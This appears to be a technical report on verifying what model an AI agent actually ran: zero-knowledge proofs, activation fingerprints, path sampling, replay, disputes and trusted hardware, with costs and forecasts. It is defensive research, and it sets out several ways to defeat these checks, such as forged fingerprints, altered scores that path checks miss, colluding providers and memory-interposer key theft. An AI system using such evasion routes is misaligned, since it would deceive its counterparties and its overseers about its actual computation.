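Two companies that trust the same chip maker can rely on its protected hardware instead, which is easier. But the hardware's reports cover only that hardware, and the supplier could still own other machines.

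### Building a new agent together

Another proposal is for the two agents to build a third one. They agree on its code, watch each other build it, and then hand over their resources to it. Neither has to find out what code the other was running.

A simple model shows why this could work. Two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. Each submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program. A player can then let a machine make its move. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if both players have handed over their moves and otherwise defects. If both hand over their moves, the machine cooperates for both and each gets 2. A player who doesn't hand over its move faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 1. Submitting the program and handing over the move is therefore an equilibrium, as with two copies of CliqueBot,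 but here neither player has to read the other's own code.

The model assumes a trustworthy construction service. In practice, the two sides could wipe a machine's memory and then load the agreed program together. For an agreement between the United States and China, the research note on compute verification suggests the even simpler option of putting the processors in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each one together.

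The harder problem is that joint construction controls only the resources the agents hand over. In the model, each player has a single move, so a player that gives it up has no other way to cheat. A real supplier could keep a secret bank account, a second warehouse or a copy of its old agent. The buying agent would then have to find out what its peer still owns instead of what code it is running.

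That question is sometimes easier. In the pump sale, the buyer and supplier could write a program together, then put the buyer's payment and the supplier's pumps under its control. An independent warehouse would hold the pumps and release them only on the program's instructions. The buyer wouldn't need to know what else the supplier owns, because no other program could ship these pumps or collect this payment.

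This works because the two sides can list in advance everything that matters to the deal and put it behind a gateway. If the supplier's agent also promises not to break into the buyer's network, no gateway can enforce that promise, because an attacker doesn't need anyone to accept its actions. The committed model could make the promise sincerely and prove that it generated every word, while another program on rented processors carried out the attack.

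## Cheaper checks and what they give up

Even with a full proof, the buying agent can't learn what else its peer is running, and making the proof takes far more computing than the reply. A buyer might therefore accept a weaker check that takes less computing. These checks replace cryptographic soundness with some other assumption, for instance that the provider won't attempt a clever forgery or that two companies won't collude. Several also require someone to rerun the model.

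### Fingerprints of activations

A provider can send a small sample of the model's activations along with the reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output for every 32 new tokens. The provider finds the polynomial that passes through their positions and values, and sends its two-byte coefficients instead of the positions and values themselves.

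Suppose the provider kept only two activations, 9 at position 2 and 30 at position 5. The line through these points is 7*X* − 5, so the provider sends 7 and −5. The checker runs the model on the same text and finds its own largest activations. If they are 9 at position 2 and 31 at position 5, the checker compares them with the line's values, 9 and 30, and accepts the small difference as rounding. If the provider used another model, the checker's largest activations will usually be at other positions. At position 4, for example, the line gives 23, which is unrelated to the activation there.

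A fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's last layer. The fingerprints for a 1,000-token reply take about 8 kilobytes. In tests on several types of processor, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms.

The checker needs the weights because it has to compute the activations itself. It still has to re-run the model, but it works faster than the provider did because it can process the finished reply in a single pass.

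A fingerprint also doesn't show that the model chose the words. The supplier's operator could write the reply by hand, run the committed model once over the finished text, and send the fingerprint from that run. The fingerprint would be genuine because the activations depend only on the weights and the text. *DiFR* guards against this by comparing the tokens too. The supplier and the checker use the same sampling seed, so nearly all the tokens in an honest reply should be the ones the checker's copy of the model would pick. This test needs at most 300 tokens to detect a model whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. A variant that sends random combinations of activations can detect a wrong set-up from as few as two tokens.

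### Random paths through the computation

Anchuri and colleagues avoid the re-run by checking only a thin thread of the computation:

1. The provider runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over all the activations, and sends the root with the reply.
2. The buying agent sends a random number. It selects one output score, then one of the activations that went into that score, and so on back to the prompt.
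3. For each number on this path, the provider opens the number itself, all the activations that went into it, and the weights that multiplied them.
4. The buying agent checks the openings against the roots for the activations and the weights, then recomputes each number on the path.

Checking isolated numbers would be less effective than checking a path. In the researchers' tests, different models had similar activations in the early layers, so a random spot check there would often pass even if the provider had run a different model. A path always goes through the late layers and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

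The researchers compared their method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, using one consumer graphics card for the timings:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Checking time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

This faster method gives a much weaker guarantee. It is meant to catch a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's activations. It distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version on all 25 texts tested. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that would fit a false output, and none of the roughly 3.5 million paths they tested through one set of forgeries came close to passing. They stress that stronger attacks may exist.

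An operator could cheat with a very small change. Llama-2-7B computes 32,000 output scores, and the operator could run the right model, then raise one token's score above the others in the committed record. Only a path that starts at that score would expose the change, and a path has a one in 32,000 chance of starting there. Starting every path at the chosen token's score would stop this forgery, but the operator could make a small change elsewhere. In general, one path finds a single altered number in a layer of *N* numbers with probability at most 1/*N*. Soundness against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models.

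Using more paths improves the chance of detection, but slowly. The buying agent would need about 12,000 paths to have a 95% chance of finding one altered number among 4,096. At 3.4 megabytes each, those paths would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model.

Anchuri and colleagues suggest that penalties could make up for a low chance of detection. This works well against a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model on thousands of requests, but badly for the pump sale, where one false sentence may be enough. If the supplier stood to gain $50,000 and the chance of detection were one in 32,000, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 billion to deter a lie.

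The buying agent also has to choose the path itself, because if a hash chose it, the operator could retry in private until the path missed the forgery. And each opening reveals activations and weights. The provider could instead prove in zero knowledge that the numbers on the path are consistent, which should take far less computation than proving the whole model, but the researchers leave this to future work.

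### Replay by a third party

The laboratory that tested the supplier's model already has the weights, so it could repeat the computation for the buyer. It would need the supplier's private prompt, and the buyer would have to trust its verdict. It would also need a way to reproduce the provider's results bit for bit, since ordinary floating-point results depend on the batch size and the software.

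Providers can use software that gives the same result at every batch size. Cankaya cites about 20% lower throughput for an early version, but DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. *Vosti* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that the software is deterministic. It passed all 5,488 bit-for-bit comparisons on seven models and finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but is still slower than vLLM's default settings. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with fast software whose results can vary, then recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape. It releases a token only if the two results agree, and otherwise goes back and tries again.

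Cankaya shows that the provider can also keep its usual software and log the conditions that determine the rounding. Of these, only the batch size changes from request to request, so the log needs one whole number per forward pass, plus a few details if the server reads prompts and generates text in the same pass. The log must also include the sampling settings. The overhead for the provider is negligible. The method fails only for the few truly random routines mentioned earlier, which Cankaya found in some software for compressed weights.

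The provider can log a hash of one late result, such as the last layer's output for the last token of a long text, instead of storing all the activations. Almost any change earlier in the computation would alter that hash.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that re-running every request would cancel the benefit of using someone else's computer, so replay is useful for checking a sample. If a provider misreports one request in a thousand, 3,200 random replays have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported request. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the raw arithmetic for these replays in a day. Imitating a graphics processor's rounding would take at least ten times as long. The buying agent could instead ask for a replay of only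 the reply about defects.

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, replace the laboratory with a network of verifiers who have deposited money:

1. The operator publishes the encrypted request and reply, with a signed receipt that contains their hashes.
2. Anyone can challenge the result before a deadline.
3. After a challenge, a randomly chosen committee re-runs the request inside protected hardware, which receives the decryption key only after showing which code it runs.
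4. Each member compares its output with the operator's, byte by byte. If fewer than two thirds find a match, the operator loses its deposit.

If no one challenges the result, the scheme takes little more computation than ordinary inference. But it assumes that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposits are honest, that the protected hardware is secure, and that everyone uses the same type of graphics processor.

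### Disputes between two providers

A client could instead hire two rival providers to run the same model. If they return the same reply, the client accepts it. If the replies differ, a referee with little computing power can work out which provider to believe, as long as at least one is honest.

Suppose the computation has eight steps, and the providers agree on the input but not on the result. The referee asks each provider for a hash of everything it computed up to step 4, and the hashes match. The hashes for step 6 differ, and so do those for step 5. The computations therefore first differ at step 5, which is the only step the referee recomputes. In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, every entry in the record includes a hash of all the earlier ones, so two records that have diverged can't appear to agree again and mislead the search. Each question halves the range, so about 40 questions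 are enough for the 600 billion numbers in Solberg's record of a 16,384-token text.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows a dispute between providers down to one operation, such as a matrix product. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Honest providers with different processors must get identical results, so *Verde* uses routines that always add numbers in the same order. These slow down large matrix products by less than 30%, and a Llama model with a billion weights by about 60%. With two providers, running that model would cost about 3.2 times as much as usual.

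The method also works for training, where full proofs are still limited to small networks. Each provider saves and hashes its weights at regular points. With 20 such points at each stage of the search, the providers have to repeat less than 6% of the run to settle a dispute.

Two providers that collude can return the same false answer, so no dispute starts. In the pump sale, the company that trained the model would have to give its secret weights to a second provider outside the supplier's control. That provider would also see the supplier's private prompt.

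### Tests hidden in a private prompt

Some cryptographic methods let a server run a model on a prompt that it can't read. In secure multi-party computation, the client splits each number into random shares and gives them to different servers. Modulo 97, for example, it could split 7 into 60 and 44, and neither share reveals anything about the 7. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use this secrecy to test the servers:

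1. A trusted party runs the model on many sequences of three tokens and records the resulting scores.
2. The client picks one of these sequences and hides its tokens at random places in the prompt. It sets the attention step so that they interact only with each other and can't affect the reply.
3. The servers run the model on the hidden prompt and return the scores for every position.
4. The client compares the scores of the three test tokens with the recorded ones.

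The servers can't identify the test tokens, so the tests would reveal a cheaper model. By the researchers' distance measure, honest runs differed by at most 10.9, while a single fine-tuning step changed the scores by at least 471.

The servers could still skip a token. In a prompt with 128 tokens besides the three tests, a skipped token has a 98% chance of not being a test. A second version of the protocol therefore mixes one of 100 secret noise patterns into the prompt, and a small classifier tries to identify the pattern from the model's output at every position. A server that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing its pattern. But the classifier is right only about 99% of the time. If its errors at different tokens were independent, an honest server would pass at all 128 positions only 28% of the time.

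With two servers and Llama-2-7B, this version took 22 seconds to produce one token and 2,260 seconds to produce 100. Pal and colleagues report that zkLLM was about 15 times slower, taking 370 seconds for one token and 35,860 seconds for 100. The 100-token comparison is misleading because it counts a separate proof for each token, although one proof can cover the whole reply. On the same type of processor, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens with a larger model, so a single proof of the 100-token reply should take less time than the 2,260-second private run.

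The scheme assumes that the servers don't pool their shares and that the model's weights are public. It would suit a buying agent that rents computers to run an open model on its own secrets. In the pump sale, the secrets belong to the supplier, whose operator has to know its own prompt and could run both servers.

### Trusted hardware

With a trusted execution environment, the provider runs the model once, and the hardware signs a statement about the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current processors. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine on the main processor, encrypts its memory, and signs a hash of the software loaded at launch. The graphics processor signs a separate report about itself. The buying agent checks both signatures against the manufacturers' keys.

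The statement identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is free of mistakes. If this software computes the root of the weights as it loads them and signs the result, the buying agent also learns which model ran, without seeing the model. The same software could run a probe or call the agent's tools. Covering these steps with a proof would take a lot of computation.

The hardware may attest to only a small part of the software, however. In the design described in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a chip measures each stage of start-up, and the final hash covers a small loader that decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part so that engineers can change it often. This design protects the secrecy of users' data and the model's weights. A buyer who wants to know how the agent uses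 the model's replies would need an attestation that covers more of the software.

The slowdown comes mainly from moving data. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts everything that passes between the main processor and the graphics processor, and starting each routine takes slightly longer. The guardrail system described earlier ran 25% to 38% slower in protected hardware, a tiny slowdown compared with that of a full proof. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between several H100s, but the newer B100 encrypts both.

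#### Attacks with a memory interposer

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use an interposer, a small device that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists both papers under the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a related attack, WireTap, on the server version of Intel's older SGX system.

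TEE.fail exploits the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. Suppose one address always stores 0 as A7 and 1 as 3C. An attacker who sees A7, 3C, A7 learns that the first and last bits are equal and the middle one differs, so knowing any one of them reveals the other two. With enough such observations, the attacker can extract secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same place in memory and uses the overlap to extract secrets. A full fix would require changing the encryption circuits inside the processor.

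If the stolen secrets include the key that signs attestations, the attacker can sign an attestation for any software. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the attack device by hand. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware is trustworthy and explicitly excludes physical attacks. Anthropic relies on its computing providers for physical security.

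That assumption is reasonable when a company rents machines from a large cloud provider, but it is a poor one about a peer, whose operator may own the machine and have a motive to forge the statement. The buying agent should therefore insist that the supplier's agent run in a data centre the supplier doesn't control. The buying agent then has to trust the data centre's staff as well as the chip makers, and it needs evidence that the machine really is there.

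### Who re-runs the model

Random paths and trusted hardware don't require a second run of the model. Hidden test tokens don't either, but a trusted party has to run the model beforehand to record the correct scores. Fingerprints, replay and refereed disputes still require a second run, done by someone else who has the weights. For a secret model, that would be the laboratory or a second provider, and the buying agent would have to rely on them.

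| Method | Does the checker need the weights? | Does anyone re-run the model? | Does it reveal activations? | What if the peer is a capable adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | No | Only the prover | No | It has to break the cryptography or find a flaw in the proof system |
| Activation fingerprint | Yes | Yes, the checker | A few | It can make a genuine fingerprint for a reply the model didn't write, unless the checker also tests the tokens |
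| Random path | Only those on the path | No | Yes, around the path | It can change a few numbers that the path will probably miss |
| Replay | Yes | Yes, for selected requests | The checker computes them all | It can cheat on a request that nobody replays |
| Refereed dispute | The providers do, and the referee needs those for one step | Yes, the second provider | Those in the disputed step | It succeeds if it controls both providers |
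| Hidden test tokens | Only a small part, but they must be public | No, after the scores are recorded | The last layer's, to the client | It succeeds if the servers pool their shares |
| Trusted hardware | No | No | No | With physical access, it may steal keys and forge the statement |

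## How far the techniques would have to advance

If full proofs were fast and inexpensive enough, the buying agent wouldn't need the cheaper checks. How fast and inexpensive they must be depends on the use. Two companies signing a ten-year contract can wait a day for a proof, but an agent that orders spare parts a thousand times a day can't wait that long for each order.

### Three uses

The table compares rough requirements for three uses with the figures for late 2026. There are no agreed thresholds, so the requirements are judgements about what each use could tolerate. An overhead below 1 means proving takes less computation than running the model.

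| | One-off agreement | Routine checks between agents | Proof of every token | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10 | Below 1 | Mostly 40 to 95 |
| Delay | A day | 10 seconds | 1 second | 80 seconds to 13 minutes |
| Context | 100,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens (FlashProve) or 16,384 (Sable) |
| Proof size | 10 GB | 1 MB | 100 kB per reply | 19 to 500 MB |
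| Privacy | Weights and private prompts, for decades | The same, over millions of proofs | The same, over billions of proofs | FlashProve hides the weights, Sable doesn't |

A one-off agreement might be a large supply contract or a deal between AI developers. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Today's overhead, delay and proof size are already low enough for such uses. The main obstacles are context length and privacy.

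Two of Sable's measurements, for a batch of four texts and for one long text, give a rough formula for longer contexts. With *L* tokens in a text, proving Qwen2.5-32B takes about

12.5 + 0.00072*L* milliseconds per token,

where the second term comes from attention. A text of 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages, would take one processor 2.3 hours and cost about $6. A million tokens would take eight and a half days and cost about $500, which is still a small sum for a contract worth millions. But Sable already runs out of memory at 32,000 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* draws the same conclusion from its own measurements, that memory limits what a system can prove before data movement limits how fast it can prove it.

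Routine checks would need improvements in nearly every row. Proving every token is much further away because it would require cutting today's overhead by a factor of about 40 to 95.

### A budget for one deliberation

Suppose the supplier's agent reads its inspection records and reasons about an offer, using 10,000 tokens in all. Its model resembles Llama 4 Maverick, with about 17 billion weights in use for each token, and the weights are secret. Nobody has published a proof of this kind, but FlashProve's measurements allow an estimate:

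1. One window of 1,024 tokens takes 59 seconds and 24 windows take 221. If there is a fixed part and an equal amount for each window, the fixed part is about 52 seconds and each window adds about 7. (This rule predicts 130 tokens per second for 64 windows, close to the 123 that Razzaq reports.)
2. The deliberation is as long as 9.8 windows, which adds 69 seconds to the fixed part, for a total of 121.
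3. One long text needs more attention than ten short ones. By the formula above, each token takes about 1.5 times as long to prove in a text of 10,000 tokens as in one of 1,024. If Maverick behaves like Qwen2.5-32B, this adds 34 seconds.
4. FlashProve checks one output token per window. To check all of them, the prover has to compute scores at every position. In Qwen2.5-32B this last multiplication uses about 780 million weights, which is 5% of 17 billion, so allow another 8 seconds.
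5. The proof should be small enough to send with an offer, which requires recursion. Solberg estimates that the first recursive layer would add about 10% to Sable's proving time. The same share here is 16 seconds.

The proof would take about 180 GPU-seconds in total, which would cost 12.5 cents at the $2.50 per hour that Solberg uses for a different processor of similar speed. The one-time commitment adds about three milliseconds per batch if the provider uses it fully.

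Proving on one processor would cause a delay of three minutes, plus the time to check the proof. The deliberation itself could take ten seconds, since NVIDIA reports that eight of its Blackwell processors generated over 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 4 Maverick. Eighteen processors could cut the proving time to ten seconds if the work divided perfectly, but the cost would stay the same.

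Other systems give different estimates. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a rate of 53 tokens per second for the company Attestable, with a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. Scaled to 17 billion weights, this rate gives about 100 seconds for the deliberation, as does Sable's rate for Qwen2.5-32B. Sable's rate for its own mixture of experts gives about 700 seconds. The cost is therefore between 7 and 49 cents.

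Twelve cents is negligible in a sale of forty pumps. It would be prohibitive for an agent that sells answers at a cent each.

### Proving a random sample

The operator of an agent that sends many messages doesn't have to prove them all. The operator can commit to every message, and the checker then picks 300 at random and demands proofs for those. If 1% of the messages didn't come from the committed model, the checker has a 95% chance of catching at least one. As with the segments of a training run, that chance doesn't depend on the total number, so the savings grow with the number of messages. The table assumes 300 proofs, each with an overhead factor of 80.

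| Messages sent | Average overhead | Chance of catching 1% cheating | Chance of catching one particular forged message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | At least 95% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0024 | 95% | 0.003% |

With an exact integer model, the operator needs very little extra computation to commit to its messages. It only has to hash each prompt, sampling seed and reply, because these and the weights determine every activation. It can recompute the activations later for the few messages it has to prove. But it has to use the integer model for all its messages, because it can't know which ones the checker will pick.

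*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies selective proofs to commercial language models. It targets deviations that make or save a provider money, such as substituting a cheaper model, compressing the weights too much or billing for too many tokens. Sampling suits these deviations because a provider has to cheat often to profit.

Random checks rarely catch a single decisive forgery, as the last column of the table shows. The buying agent should therefore check a random sample of ordinary messages and always demand a proof of any message it relies on, such as the statement about defects. It can choose which messages need a proof after reading them, provided the operator has already committed to them. At 12.5 cents per proof, 300 random checks a month would cost $37.50.

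### How fast proving has become cheaper

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, January 2023) compared six proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. It presented the results as a reason to build a prover specifically for machine learning.

The closest comparison for language models is between zkLLM in 2024 and FlashProve in November 2026, since both hide the weights. Proving time per weight per token fell from 30.2 picoseconds to 0.56, which is 54-fold in about two and a half years, or roughly fivefold per year. But the FlashProve figure is for a full batch. With a single window, the improvement is only about eightfold.

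Sable's improvement over zkLLM gives a similar rate. Dividing that improvement by the 3.5-fold difference in processor cores, to remove the effect of better hardware, leaves an improvement of 11 to 18 times, or about threefold per year. This slower rate is the relevant one for overhead, because a faster processor speeds up the model as well as the proof.

Much of the remaining improvement comes from smaller fields. Multiplying two 255-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit words, while multiplying two of Sable's numbers takes one, not counting the reduction modulo the prime. Sharing work across tokens also helps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured fine-tuning proofs and found that the time to open the commitments to fixed weights stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens, so the opening time per token falls as the text gets longer.

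The rest is careful programming. Many of Sable's layers have the same shape, so Solberg recorded the prover's instructions for one layer and replayed them for the others. This cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 133 seconds to 106, and the proof stayed byte-for-byte identical. Later, removing repeated passes over the model and other delays reduced the time to 92.5 seconds.

Two or three systems are too few for a confident forecast. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, an overhead of 80 would fall to 10 in about two years and below 1 in about four. But developers can gain from switching to smaller fields only once. Inference is also becoming more efficient. NVIDIA attributes a fourfold increase in Llama 4 Maverick's speed to new software. If a provider's costs fell by the same factor, the overhead of an unchanged proof would quadruple.

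### What could lower the overhead further

Solberg considered more aggressive ways of exploiting small numbers and estimated that they would save only about 1% of Sable's proving time. Better software could save more time. Before writing the prover, Solberg calculated from the hardware's specifications that a proof should take about 38 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 254 seconds for 16,384. The finished prover takes 2.5 and 1.6 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, since the largest lookup steps already use 83% to 88% of the processor's memory bandwidth.

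Special-purpose chips could bring a larger gain, but there is little evidence about their effect on language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews 20 accelerators for proof systems. Only three were tested on machine learning, all of them on convolutional networks, which mostly process images. Chip designers usually speed up one operation, and the next slowest then becomes the bottleneck. If an operation takes 40% of the proving time and a chip makes it ten times faster, the whole proof still takes 64% as long as before. Existing processors also have unused capacity, because until very recently provers did not use the tensor cores, the circuits that give AI chips most of their speed.

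Developers could also design models that are easier to prove. In some current models, most layers let each token attend only to a window of recent ones. If five out of six layers of Qwen2.5-32B had a window of 1,024 tokens, the formula above gives a proving time at 16,384 tokens of about 15 milliseconds per token, down from 24.3. Number formats matter too. Solberg changed how the integer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B divides precision between two inputs to the attention scores, which removed 53% of its perplexity gap without adding proving time. A company that trained a model in integers from the start might avoid much of the gap.

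Recursion would add to the proving time, although it would need several times less computation with the proof-friendly hash functions that Solberg avoids. Existing results show how hard it is to get speed, small proofs and privacy together. Song reports a zero-knowledge commitment to 134 million values with a proof of only 1.4 megabytes, but committing and opening took 12.5 seconds. Sable commits to 117 billion values and completes its whole proof in 92.5 seconds. That is over 100 times faster per value, but the proof is 100 times larger and isn't zero-knowledge.

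Theory doesn't rule out a much lower overhead. In 2022, Noga Ron-Zewi and Ron Rothblum constructed a proof system for general computations in which the prover's work is at most a constant multiple of the original computation, whatever its size. But the constant could be 2 or 2,000. The result also allows a fixed chance of error, so a prover would have to repeat the protocol to match Sable's security. Sable's overhead on Qwen2.5-32B already stays at a factor of 41 to 50 as the text grows from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, so the problem there is the size of that factor.

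Suppose better software halved the overhead, models that are easier to prove reduced it by another third, and new hardware made proving three times faster relative to inference. An overhead of 80 would then fall to about 9, which is low enough for routine checks. Getting it below 1 would require a further ninefold reduction, and nobody has shown how to achieve that.

### What practitioners expect

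On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted a workshop on verifying AI development, attended by over 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which would reveal an insider who tampered with a model in use. FlashProve appeared less than six months after the workshop.

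Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois said in a talk that researchers had narrowed the gap between proving and inference over the previous two years. The summary calls real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". Real-time proofs mainly require a short delay, which a provider can partly achieve by using more processors, so they could arrive while the overhead is still too high to prove everything. The summary also says that many of the methods discussed, which included trusted hardware and power sensors, aren't ready to deploy at scale.

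In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are optimistic that states could verify rules about computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes relies on simple verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have inspected, so it doesn't depend on reducing the computation that proofs require. They expect much less progress on mobile systems such as AI-enabled weapons, where secrecy makes inspection politically difficult.

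Some pessimistic estimates rest on a misunderstanding. In January 2025, Ong and colleagues wrote that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. These figures match zkLLM's commitment time (986 seconds) and proving time (803 seconds), each multiplied by 2,000. Ong and colleagues therefore seem to have counted the one-time commitment once per token and mistaken proving time for checking time. At Sable's rate for Qwen2.5-32B, a single proof of all 2,000 tokens would take roughly a minute.

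### If proofs cost nothing

If proofs were free and instant, the supplier could prove every token its agent produced, a probe's score at each token, and every step of the model's training. Proofs of training would benefit most, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the overhead of proving even a small fine-tuning step at a factor of about 1,000. Handling longer contexts, making proofs smaller, keeping data private over the long term and covering an agent's tools are also engineering problems, and partial solutions to each already exist.

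Even if proofs required no extra computation, they would not establish whether a low probe score means honesty, whether the records in the prompt are true, what else the operator is running, or whether the declared training data contain a hidden backdoor.

Zero-knowledge proofs could indirectly help establish what a probe score means. The buying agent now has to rely on one laboratory's tests of a secret model. If proofs took no extra computation, dozens of independent groups could send the model their own questions, receive proved probe scores, and compare how often the probe detects a lie, without seeing the weights. The groups would still need questions for which they already knew what the model believed.
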